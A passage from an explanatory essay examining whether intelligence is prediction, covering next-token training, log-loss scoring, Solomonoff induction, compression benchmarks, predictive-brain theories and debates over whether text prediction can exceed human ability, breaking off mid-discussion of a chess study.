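# Is Prediction the Core of Intelligence? World Models, Fitness Functions and the Limits of Next-Token Training

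## What prediction, world models and goals are

In machine learning and statistics, a prediction is a probability given to something before anyone observes it. Large language models, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge from predicting text. Their success has given new support to an old claim that intelligence is prediction, and that everything else follows from predicting well. One way to examine the claim is to imagine a system that always gave the right probability for anything it was asked to predict, and to consider what it would still lack.

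A perfect predictor could give a doctor a patient's chance of recovery under each of two drugs without recommending either. The doctor supplies the question and the preference for recovery, and a poisoner could use the same numbers to choose the worse drug. So perhaps a perfect predictor lacks a goal. But it may take very little to turn one into an agent. A short program could use it to predict the result of every available action, then take the action with the best result. That program would still need a rule for what counts as best. And nobody has a perfect predictor, so much depends on how people train the imperfect ones.

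### Next-token prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Its fixed vocabulary lists every token it can handle. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six openly documented models, gives a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens for five of them.

Next-token prediction means training a model to assign high probability to the token that comes next in a text. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and author, explains it with a chunk of five tokens. Shifting the chunk by one place yields four prediction problems: the second token given the first, the third given the first two, and so on. For each problem, the network outputs one score per vocabulary entry, and a function called softmax turns those scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The correct answer is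 always the next token in the text, so nobody has to label the data.

The log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true token. Suppose the text reads "The kettle began to whistle", with each word a token, and after "to" the model gives 0.5 to "boil" and 0.25 to "whistle". With logarithms to base 2, the loss is 2 bits. It would have been 1 bit if the model had given 0.5 to "whistle". Every halving of the probability adds a bit, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 6.6 bits. (Most training programs use natural logarithms, so Raschka gives the loss for 0.5 as 0.693, which is 1 bit in another unit.) Losses add up along a text because probabilities multiply. Ten tokens at 0.5 each have a joint probability of 1 in 1,024 and a total loss of 10 bits.

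Training minimises the average of these costs over N tokens:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

The θ stands for the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. Backpropagation calculates how a small change to each weight would raise or lower the loss. An optimiser then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats on new text.

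During training, the model predicts each token from the true preceding text, even where its own best guess for an earlier token was wrong. This is called teacher forcing. When the model is used to generate text, a program picks a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again, so each new prediction depends on the tokens already picked. This is called autoregressive generation.

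### Why the score is a logarithm

Simpler scores go wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write on the risks of advanced AI, work through a case in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an essay on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Pay a forecaster in proportion to the probability she gave to whatever happened, and suppose she thinks rain has an 80% chance. Reporting 80% earns her 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. (The essay prints 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) Reporting 100% earns her 0.8, so the payment trains her to overstate. Log loss has the opposite effect:

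| Reported chance of rain (belief: 80%) | Average payment under the simple rule | Average log loss, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 0.80 | infinite |

Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) write S(P, Q) for the expected score of forecast P when outcomes follow distribution Q. The score is strictly proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P, with equality only when P is Q. They trace the idea back at least to I. J. Good in 1952.

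For log loss the reason is short. The expected loss from reporting P when outcomes follow Q splits into two parts:

expected log loss = H(Q) + D(Q‖P)

H(Q) is the entropy of Q, the uncertainty in the outcome itself, and does not depend on P. D(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from reporting P instead of Q. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. In the rain example, the entropy is the 0.72 bits in the second row. So even a perfect predictor has a loss above zero when the available information does not determine the outcome.

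Other scores, such as the quadratic score, are also strictly proper, but the logarithmic score has two advantages. When there are more than two possible outcomes, it is the only proper score (up to constants) that depends solely on the probability given to what happened, a result that *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) credits to Parry and colleagues. It also gives the same total however the forecaster divides up the question. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground, which a forecaster can treat as one question or two. In text, a model gets the same total score for a word whether it is one token or three, provided the word's overall probability is the same.

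A good score does not guarantee that a model's predictions are true. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) states that a model's expected score is best only when its distribution matches that of the data. If the documents in a corpus mostly repeat a false belief, a model that expects that belief in such documents gets a lower loss than one that expects the truth. The theorem also doesn't establish whether a finite network, trained for a finite time on finite data, gets near the optimum.

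### World models, policies and what scores them

A policy is a rule for what a system does in each situation. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) writes it as π(a | h, g), the probability of taking action a given a task g and a history h of past observations and actions.

A world model is an internal representation that lets a system work out what would follow from a state and an action. Zhu admits that the literature uses the term loosely, and he defines it more broadly as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. The action in the narrower definition matters. For example, a model trained to predict the next frame of dashboard video can do well by averaging over what drivers usually do at that point in the road. But it may not be able to predict what would happen if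 this driver braked now, because the video never recorded the pedals.

The same training can produce a policy and a world model together. Zhu shows this by factoring the joint probability of an action a and the observation o′ that follows it:

p(o′, a | h, g) = π(a | h, g) × p(o′ | h, a, g)

The first factor is a policy, and the second predicts the action's consequence. A next-token predictor trained on written logs that alternate between actions and results has to learn both, since the next token sometimes belongs to an action and sometimes to a result. But the policy it learns this way imitates what the people or programs in the logs tended to do, whether they did it well or badly. Goal-directed competence also requires the ability to choose actions that bring about a given outcome, and to change them when circumstances change.

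A fitness function is a rule that scores behaviour by its results, and so determines which policies are better and which behaviours are selected. The fitness function is reproductive success in evolution and reward in reinforcement learning, where training makes behaviour more likely when it earns more reward. A utility function scores outcomes by how much an agent prefers them, and is used in the same way to select among the options the agent considers before acting.

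The standard result about utility is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. As Yudkowsky and Soares roughly state it, anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or well described by a set of probabilities plus a utility function. The theorem does not restrict which outcomes rank high. Reward and utility are both numbers attached to results, but a trainer computes reward and applies it from outside, whereas a utility function summarises the agent's own choices. A model trained on a reward may or may not come to prefer what the reward measured.

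Log loss scores a predictor against data, while a fitness function scores behaviour by its consequences. Two good predictors with the same information should reach similar probabilities because they are judged against the same observations, but two good generals on opposite sides of a war will still pursue different results. If Anyone Builds It puts this as "Accuracy converges; steering does not," where steering is Yudkowsky and Soares's word for choosing actions that lead to some outcome. They concede in a footnote that much steering skill is the same whatever the goal, since a driving instructor can teach a pupil without knowing where the pupil will want to go.

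The contrast is not entirely clean, because log loss is itself a rule for selecting among predictors. Each update moves the weights towards values that predict better, much as reward moves a policy towards behaviour that gets more reward. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards that a forecaster wishes to maximise, and note that Bayesian statisticians often call them utilities. One could reasonably describe next-token training as reinforcement learning with log probability as the reward.

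It would leave out the consequences of the model's outputs. Under teacher forcing, the probabilities a model gives at one position don't affect the text that comes next, so no setting of the weights can improve the score by making later text easier to predict. Once a model's outputs affect what it has to deal with later and its score depends on the outcome, training can reward it for influencing what happens.

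### How a language model of 2026 is made

Developers begin with pretraining, which is next-token prediction on a very large body of text. This stage takes most of the computing power, and a model that has had only this stage is called a base model. The K2 Team trained its largest model, with 375 billion weights, on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages. About 10 trillion of those tokens are synthetic, meaning that the team produced them with generation pipelines, so "human text", as pretraining data is often described, is becoming a loose description. The team then continued next-token prediction on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more selective material, including records of AI agents working through tasks.

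Supervised fine-tuning, or tuning on examples, usually comes next. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes it as the same next-word training on a smaller set of curated dialogues, in which a user asks something and an assistant answers well. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives nearly the same formula for both stages, except that fine-tuning counts only the tokens of the response. So the model is still a predictor with a log loss, but it now predicts what a good assistant would write.

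Training on human preferences adjusts a language model towards answers people prefer, rather than towards the next token of an existing document. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their judgements, and further training shifts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation needs less computation and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model.

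Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks scores answers with a test instead of human preferences. A program can run code or compare a mathematical answer with the known one. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of Mellum 2 chose this method because the answer to every prompt in their training set could be checked unambiguously, so they didn't need a reward model, whose errors might outweigh the training signal. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, reports that developers often skip preference tuning for such tasks.

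The tasks can be long. For its largest model, the K2 Team trained separate copies for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (including when to abstain). Each copy acted in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, a verifier scored the outcome, and training made successful behaviour more likely. The team then merged the copies by combining their weights and trained the result on another round of demonstrations, so the order of the stages can vary.

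Commercial developers disclose less, but the outline of their training is similar. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits its September 2026 flagship to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, over a million hours each of audio and video (partly as transcripts and captions), output from earlier GPT models, and examples of office work that professionals created for training. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning.

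Frontier systems of 2026 are therefore not pure text predictors. If Astra solves a problem, text prediction, images, demonstrations or reward may have helped, and we cannot tell how much each contributed from the finished system alone. Base models and comparisons between successive training stages provide better evidence about prediction. Outsiders can make such comparisons with the K2 Team's models, because the team has released intermediate versions from every stage.

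### The main views

Defenders of the prediction view say a model that predicts text well enough must learn the processes that produced the text. Their mathematical ideal is Solomonoff induction, which weights every computable explanation of the data by its simplicity. Critics of text-only learning reply that writing records only part of reality, so even an excellent text predictor may miss much of how the world works. Yudkowsky and Soares count prediction as half of intelligence and steering as the other half, though they add that very good prediction requires some steering, such as planning experiments. On an evolutionary view, accuracy is a means to fitness, and selection keeps it only where its benefit to fitness exceeds the resources it uses. Zhu sees less of a divide between prediction and steering, because predicting an action and predicting its result are both conditional predictions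 that one model can learn.

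## The case that intelligence is prediction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, described a predictor that can learn any pattern a computer program can generate. It can predict data that depend on physics or grammar without being taught either. Although nobody can build it, defenders of the prediction view therefore treat it as the ideal that real learning systems approximate.

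### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit of a sequence. Since bits can encode text, images or measurements, this restriction costs little. The method considers every program that reproduces the data so far, whatever the program would print afterwards, and gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. For data x, the total weight is

M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

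(The sum leaves out programs that are just another program with unused bits added to the end.) The probability that the next bit is 1 is the share of this weight from programs that print a 1 next.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain the weights with coin flips. If a coin flip sets each bit of a program, the chance of getting one particular program of ℓ bits is 2^−ℓ. M(x) is therefore the chance that a computer fed with random bits prints something that begins with x. Suppose the data are a thousand ones, that a 100-bit program prints ones forever, and that a 120-bit program prints a thousand ones and then switches to zeros. Both programs fit the data perfectly, but the shorter one has 2^20 (about a million) times the weight, so it counts for far more than the longer one in predicting the next bit.

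The main theorem concerns data from any source whose probabilities a program can compute, including random sources such as a biased coin. Let μ be the true source and K(μ) the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Since Solomonoff's predictor is in effect a weighted mixture of all such sources, M(x) is at least 2^−K(μ) times μ(x), up to a constant. Taking logarithms turns this into a statement about log loss: over any amount of data, the predictor loses at most about K(μ) bits more than someone who knew the true source from the start. For a single bit, the squared gap between two probabilities is at most half the extra expected log loss in natural units, and one bit is ln 2 natural units. Hence:

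total expected squared error ≤ K(μ) × (ln 2)/2

Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, credit this result to a 1978 paper by Solomonoff. If a 1,000-bit program describes the source, the squared errors add up to at most about 347, even over an infinite sequence. When the sequence has no randomness, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) bounds the number of wrong guesses at about 1.4 times the program's length in bits, so the predictor would make at most about 1,400 in total.

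The predictor is impossible to compute because of the halting problem. Computing M(x) requires knowing which programs eventually print x, and no general procedure can determine whether a program that has run for a long time without printing anything ever will. Running more programs for longer raises the estimate of M(x) towards the true value, but one never learns how far away it still is. In a 2009 abstract, listed in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff wrote that the predictor's incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction." That seems fair as a claim about usefulness, but the error bound applies to the ideal predictor and does not carry over to the approximations people can run.

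The choice of machine is also a problem, because a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. For any string, however complicated, some universal machine can describe it in a single bit. Rathmanner and Hutter call this a philosophical nuisance and assume a "natural" machine without such built-in biases, though they concede that nobody has rigorously defined "natural". Switching machines changes the bound only by a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between them, but a large constant could still matter a lot when there is little data.

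I would be a mistake to read the theorem as a promise that simple facts are always quick to learn.

 

Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, consider someone who wants to sort black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is simple, but the source of the whole sequence includes the films themselves, so K(μ) is enormous and the bound on total error barely constrains the errors on the labels. They prove that for some computable patterns, the total error on just the bits that the pattern fixes grows without limit, though very slowly. The squared errors on those bits have a finite sum, but the best general bound they found on that sum grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program. For classification rules that run within a fixed time limit, the bound grows only polynomially. Human writing probably resembles the film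 example, because the process that produces all of it is far more complex than most of the facts a reader might want from it.

### Prediction as compression

Arithmetic coding is a mechanical way to turn a good predictor into a good compressor. The encoder divides the range from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible first token, with widths equal to the model's probabilities. It keeps the segment for the true token, divides that segment using the model's probabilities for the second token, and continues this way to the end of the text. The last segment's width is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to the true tokens, and the encoder stores a binary number that identifies this segment. A decoder with the same model can repeat the divisions to recover the tokens.

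Each time a segment's width halves, it takes one more bit to pick out, just as log loss rises by one bit each time the text's probability halves. Ten tokens, each predicted with probability 0.5, have a total log loss of 10 bits and take between 10 and 12 bits to store. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) shows that, in general, a model's log loss on a complete text and the length of the compressed text differ by at most 2 bits.

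They also ask whether every good compressor yields a good predictor. Monotone compressors, which keep texts in alphabetical order when encoding them, do. Other compressors don't always, provided that one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Suppose each document contains a long block of random-looking digits followed by the short key that generated it. A compressor that reads the whole document can store the key and drop the block. A next-token predictor reaches the block before the key, so it can do no better than chance on the digits. "Intelligence is compression" and "intelligence is prediction" are therefore closely related but different claims.

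Researchers have used compression as a test of intelligence for some time. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces the practice to a 1999 proposal by Matthew Mahoney and to the Hutter Prize of 2006, which rewards people for compressing Wikipedia text. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang and colleagues (2023) used DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B, a language model trained mostly on text, to compress images and speech. It reduced image patches to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 58.5% for PNG and 30.3% for FLAC, formats designed for images and audio. These figures exclude the model's 70 billion weights, which take about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. A decoder needs all of them, so Chinchilla is impractical for saving disk space, but the result is evidence that training on text can produce a predictor that also works on some other kinds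 of data.

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024) compared how well different models compress text with how well they answer test questions. Models that needed fewer bits per character scored higher, and the relation was close to a straight line. A correlation of −1 would be a perfect line, and the correlation was −0.951 for TriviaQA (factual knowledge), −0.890 for MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and −0.881 for HellaSwag (common sense). For coding tests, it was between −0.9 and −1.

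The newest figures, in *Information Capacity* (2025), fit the same pattern. Llama-3.1-8B, gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B scored 52.0, 61.1 and 83.4 on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. They ranked in the same order on "information capacity", a measure of compression relative to the computation a model uses, with scores of 0.0533, 0.1838 and 0.2784 on Chinese text. This comparison covers only three models, all far smaller than a frontier system.

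These correlations are impressive, but their cause is unclear. Developers with more data and computing power usually get models that both compress text better and answer questions better. The choice of text also matters. When Huang and colleagues measured compression on textbooks instead of general web pages, the correlation for MMLU strengthened from −0.890 to −0.930. Compression of a subject's texts may therefore measure knowledge of that subject more than some single quantity of intelligence. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) questions whether a relation found in ordinary prose must hold for code, which has a strict formal syntax. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) notes that these studies measure the model alone, while many current systems get much of their ability from tools and feedback.

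An obvious counterexample is a program that makes .zip files, which compresses text although nobody thinks it understands the text. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) replies that even a .zip program is sensitive to some structure, but grants that compression alone doesn't settle what a system understands. It notes that the astronomer Tycho Brahe and a stenographer both compress, but only Brahe's kind of compression makes the heavens more intelligible, because the two kinds support different predictions. I think a defender can grant this and still hold that intelligence is prediction.

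A .zip program compresses text by exploiting repeated strings, which helps it predict very little besides more of the same strings. The prediction view depends on the stronger claim that to compress varied text very well, a model must represent what the text is about. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued for that claim.

### The predictive brain

The idea that brains work by prediction is older than language models. Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who founded Palm and later turned to neuroscience, set out a version he called the memory-prediction framework in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*. In this framework, the neocortex stores sequences of patterns, recalls a whole sequence from a fragment, and uses it to predict what it will sense next. If someone moved your front door handle by a few centimetres while you were out, you would notice as soon as you reached for it, even though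 you had no conscious expectation about the handle. Hawkins takes this as a sign that the brain constantly makes predictions, and that people become aware of these predictions only when they turn out wrong.

He explains movement the same way, saying that the brain's prediction of how moving an arm will feel helps cause the arm to move. But he denies that intelligence consists in behaviour, because a person lying still in the dark can think and understand, and a theory based only on behaviour would leave that out.

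Trond Tjøstheim and Andreas Stephens of Lund University apply the idea to animals generally. Their starting point is a definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who reviewed 70 definitions of intelligence and concluded that it measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Tjøstheim and Stephens think this leaves out how organisms manage to achieve anything. They defend two theses:

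1. Intelligence can be approximated as accurate prediction.
2. General intelligence can be approximated as the ability to strip away context, find patterns and carry accurate predictions into new contexts, together with the ability to transform and compare things in the mind.

The first argument is that nerves and muscles take time to respond, so an animal whose surroundings change faster than it can react has to act on what is about to happen. An anti-aircraft gunner has the same problem and must aim at where the plane will be when the shell arrives. The second argument is that some obstacles demand better prediction than others. A fallen tree does not react to the animal, so a crude prediction is enough to get past it. Prey that dodges is harder to predict, and each improvement in a predator's predictions favours prey that is less predictable.

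The second thesis explains why an accurate predictor can still be narrow. *Portia*, a jumping spider that eats other spiders, plucks its prey's webs in rhythms adjusted to the individual spider, and it can plan a detour to a target it can no longer see. Yet it seems to learn very little over its life. Tjøstheim and Stephens would call it highly intelligent for a spider but not very general. Birds in cities, by contrast, face changing surroundings, and Tjøstheim and Stephens cite a study in which urban finches did better than rural ones at solving problems and at dropping a rule once it stopped working. Applying a prediction in a new context makes it somewhat less precise, because it discards details that were useful in the old one. But a rough prediction can still beat trial and error, and testing an action mentally uses less energy than performing it.

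The word "approximated" matters in both theses, because Tjøstheim and Stephens list several things that prediction does not cover, including motivation, creativity and the self-control needed to follow a plan. They also note that an organism may foresee events and still lack the skill to change them. So they claim that prediction is the central mechanism of intelligence, but not all of it.

### Prediction that includes one's own actions

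Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, defends a more sweeping version in his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?* and in *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence*, an essay with his colleague James Manyika. The essay describes intelligence as statistical modelling of the future, including one's own future actions, given what has happened so far. To reach for a cup of water, a person has to predict where the hand will go and what the fingers will feel, and the nervous system corrects the movement whenever the feedback differs from the prediction.

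At a higher level, the person predicts that drinking will quench their thirst. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika say that thirst is also a prediction, which the species learned over evolutionary time. An individual animal doesn't have to find out by experiment that going without water is fatal, because it descends from animals whose bodies signalled a need for water early enough. Those without such a signal died before they could reproduce. In this picture, evolution is a slow form of learning whose only feedback is whether organisms reproduce.

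Proponents of this view also use it to explain why language models turned out to be so general. Earlier AI programs usually had a specific task, such as recognising digits or playing chess, and learned what that task required. Pretraining doesn't specify a task, so the model has to learn whatever helps it predict the data. The data itself contains tasks, such as a French sentence followed by its English translation, or an exercise followed by its solution, and predicting the second part well means doing the task. Once a model can predict such text, a user can describe a new task or show a few examples, and the model continues accordingly.

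This explains breadth well but quality less well, because a model that predicts how people solve exercises must also predict their mistakes. It also does not cover the skills that current systems get from reward.

### Does "prediction" cover too much?

Agüera y Arcas and Manyika suggest that everything organisms do is a self-fulfilling prediction, and that "Life is that which predicts itself into continued existence." This definition of prediction may be so broad that nothing could count against the theory, since eating, fleeing and falling in love would all be predictions, and so would their opposites.

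Despite this objection, thirst can still be called a prediction in a loose but meaningful sense. It comes before serious harm, so it carries information about the future, and it fades before most of the water a person drinks has reached the blood. It can also be wrong. Unusually for a prediction, it is corrected mostly through the deaths of animals whose thirst is badly calibrated, rather than in the mind of the thirsty animal.

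Reaching for the cup is more troublesome. When a weather forecaster predicts rain and the day stays dry, she should revise her forecasts. If she seeded the clouds to make it rain, we wouldn't praise her accuracy. But when a hand falls short of a cup, the nervous system does what the forecaster must not do, and changes the world to fit the prediction. Most people would call a prediction of this kind an intention. (Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, treats both kinds of correction as ways to reduce the same prediction error.)

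The two can share machinery, and there are practical reasons to learn them together. A model trained on records of actions and their results learns to predict both, as Zhu's factorisation shows, and Agüera y Arcas and Manyika point to models that use the same methods to control robots. But two people sitting in front of identical glasses of water, one of them fasting, may agree completely about what drinking would feel like and what it would do to them, yet they will act differently. Saying that each correctly predicts their own behaviour doesn't explain why one predicts drinking and the other doesn't. The explanation has to mention what each of them is trying to do.

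"Intelligence is prediction" seems to cover two claims. The narrower one is that systems become intelligent largely by learning to assign accurate probabilities to what they will observe. This claim is substantive, and evidence from compression and from animals partly supports it. The wider claim, that every intention is also a prediction, may be useful for building a theory, but much of its breadth comes from how prediction is defined.

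### How a system was trained and what it became

Critics often say that a language model is "just a next-token predictor" and therefore can't really think. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that this confuses the process that shaped a system with what goes on inside it.

He compares two sets of nested processes. Evolution selected human genomes for survival and reproduction, but a genome is too small to hold everything a person needs to know, so evolution produced brains that learn. According to the theory of predictive coding, much of that learning consists of predicting the next sensory input and adjusting the connections between neurons when the prediction is wrong. AI companies, which correspond to evolution in this comparison, couldn't write down everything a model needs to know either, so they used a learning algorithm.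 The most powerful one they found was next-token prediction.

Evolution shaped human brains through reproductive success, but people don't think about reproduction while they do arithmetic. Similarly, a child may have learned to add partly because addition was the best way to predict what the teacher would say after "three plus three is", but an adult can add without thinking about what a teacher would say. Alexander argues that training a model to predict tokens may likewise produce internal procedures that look nothing like a table of which token tends to follow which.

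Alexander's example comes from Anthropic research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model has to keep track of how many characters the line already contains. A separate dimension for every possible count would use too much of the network's capacity, and a single dimension would be too coarse. Alexander, who describes his own grasp of the work as half-hearted, says the model represents the count as a helical curve in a six-dimensional space and compares it with the line's length by an operation that amounts to rotating the curve. Line breaks are tokens, so the model is doing next-token prediction, and it does this through a geometrical calculation that nobody designed.

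The example shows that being trained to predict tokens doesn't mean a model only knows which tokens go together, but it doesn't show that a model has good procedures for any other task. Alexander allows that differences between the prediction tasks of people and machines may matter. Finding out what a model's training produced requires looking inside the model or testing it.

Alexander's argument also poses a problem for the view that this section began with. If next-token prediction shaped language models but isn't what they are, then prediction likewise shaped human brains but need not be what human intelligence is. Alexander gives the example of a monk who takes a vow of celibacy even though evolution shaped his brain for reproduction. Similarly, a system shaped by prediction might do something other than predict.

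## Whether predicting human text stops at human ability

A common argument holds that a model trained on human writing can at best become as capable as the people who wrote it. A perfect imitation of a mediocre chess player loses as often as the player does, so imitating people seems unlikely to produce an ability that no person has. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (GPTs are OpenAI's language models), Yudkowsky (2023) replies that this argument confuses writing a text with predicting it, and that prediction can take abilities the writer never needed.

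### Texts that are easier to write than to predict

Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, as in "8,633, 89, 97". The writer picked two primes and multiplied them. The product comes first on the page, so a next-token predictor has to factor it to predict the rest reliably. Factoring 8,633 is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the product of two well-chosen 300-digit primes on an ordinary computer. A model that can't factor the product can do little better than guess among all primes of the right size, which gives a log loss of nearly 1,000 bits on the first factor, compared with close to zero for a model that could factor it.

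A hash function is a one-way function, like those in Mazor and colleagues' example, that turns any text into a short code. Anyone can start with passwords and compute their hashes to make a list of both, but a model given the hash first would have to reverse the function to predict the password.

Most text isn't like this, but Yudkowsky also gives ordinary examples. Researchers writing the results section of a paper report what happened in their experiment, whereas a model has to work out the results from the description of the method. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 post in the newsletter AGI Friday, gives a medical example that it credits to Yudkowsky and Soares. Doctors write case histories of a new disease that none of them understands. They just record what they see, such as bat farmers arriving with a cough and later developing a fever. To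 predict reliably which symptom comes next, or which medicine will help, a model would need something like a theory of the disease.

Human mistakes are another example. People can make mistakes without understanding them, but predicting which mistakes people will make requires knowing them well. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays a real person and guesses which errors that person would make. She can perform those errors correctly without being as error-prone herself.

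Yudkowsky concludes that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level. In the primes example, the product completely determines the factors (apart from their order), so a better predictor could avoid almost all of the 1,000 bits, which no human predictor could do. It doesn't follow that any real model will, and he says that GPT obviously won't factor large numbers.

### From the text to what produced it

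In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it. That reality includes the writers' thoughts, feelings and ideas, which he said a model could infer from their text. He suggested asking a good enough model what a person of great insight, wisdom and ability would do. Even if no such person exists, he thought, the model could extrapolate from ordinary people, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree."

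Sutskever's suggestion also addresses how to get superhuman answers from a model trained to predict human ones, which Yudkowsky's examples leave open. If a prompt looks like an ordinary exam script, a good predictor should continue it with ordinary answers, including wrong ones. Asking for an exceptional person's answers changes what the model has to predict. Whether this works depends on how well the model extrapolates beyond the people in its data.

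A related argument is that modelling is transitive, so if a model represents text and text represents the world, the model also represents the world. Tide tables, for instance, follow the positions of the moon and sun, so a model that can continue them for years outside its training data has probably learned something about how those positions change.

But transitivity fails if the model captures the text without its connection to the world. A model that memorised last year's tide table could predict it perfectly and be useless for next year's. Memorising becomes less effective as the text gets more varied and the model has to predict documents it has never seen, so the argument is stronger for trillions of tokens than for a single table. Even then, the model can learn about the world only through the world's effects on the text. If two accounts of the tides would produce exactly the same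 documents, a model trained only on text can't learn which is true.

### Is the text task harder than being human?

Yudkowsky also wrote that GPT's training task is "harder than being an actual human". The most detailed objection came from Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, who called the comparison a type error in the comments on the post. He argues that human brains also predict, and that the difficulty of predicting everything that will reach one's eyes has no upper limit either. A physicist at a particle collider, for example, would have to predict readings that depend on enormous numbers of collisions. Kulveit concludes that we can't say which task is harder without specifying how well each must be done.

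Seeing well enough to live a normal life is easier than predicting the internet almost perfectly, but this comparison sets an ordinary standard for one task and an impossible standard for the other. Kulveit also compares the levels that people and GPT-4 actually reached. Neither would match the other at its own task, so this comparison doesn't show that either task is harder. He adds that his phone can easily store a random 50,000-digit number, which no human could remember, and that very little follows from this.

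Yudkowsky replied that he agreed with much of this and had meant only that being human isn't enough to solve GPT's task. His point answers people who think a text predictor has no use for abilities that humans lack. Later reviewers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* pointed out that the task of being human isn't capped at human ability either, because more intelligent people do better at it. One reviewer said the same of practically all tasks, including chess and calculating digits of pi.

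The no-ceiling argument refutes the claim that human data imposes a strict limit, but it doesn't show that text prediction is an especially good route past human ability. A defender would need to add that text is unusually broad. Training a system to calculate ever more digits of pi would teach it nothing about medicine, whereas better prediction of all human writing could require progress in medicine, law and engineering.

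### What the objective rewards and what training finds

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, invented a game to show how little we can learn about a system's ability from how hard its task is to do perfectly. The game is rock-paper-scissors, but each player sees the opponent's move in advance in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a program that ignores the encrypted move and wins a third of the time hasn't done anything impressive.

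Kulveit similarly stresses that models have limited resources and must use them where they reduce prediction error most. People would benefit from predicting lottery numbers, and some try, but they don't learn to do it. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* adds that nobody has given a reason to expect near-perfect prediction from available architectures with any realistic size and amount of data.

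Training adjusts the weights in small steps, which is another reason to doubt that a model would learn to factor 300-digit products into primes. A half-learned factoring method would probably not lower the loss at all, so training would have nothing to build on. A theory of a disease, by contrast, can improve gradually. A model can learn first that the cough precedes the fever, then that older patients get worse fevers, then that one drug shortens them, and each step improves its predictions. The case histories are therefore a better guide than the primes to what text prediction might teach, although the primes make the logical point more clearly.

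Christiano agrees that a predictor would become much smarter than a human in the limit. He asks whether real models do their most useful thinking internally, to work out what a human would say, or through the human reasoning they predict. To test this, he proposes comparing a model's direct forecast of how a news story will turn out with the forecast it reaches by predicting the written, step-by-step reasoning of a person thinking about the story. If the second forecast is better, an important part of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people use. Such a model could still outperform any one person by combining steps from many people, but it would depend heavily on human methods.

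### Does predicting mistakes make a model worse?

Kulveit also questions the example of the actress. He thinks the simplest way to predict someone's systematic errors is often to emulate the process that causes them. A model that did this might not compute the right answer when predicting a weak player.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested this in chess using Maia-2, a network trained to predict human players' moves from the position and the players' ratings. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a serious blunder for low-rated players and the best move for high-rated ones. Then they kept the position and the network's weights fixed and changed only the rating.

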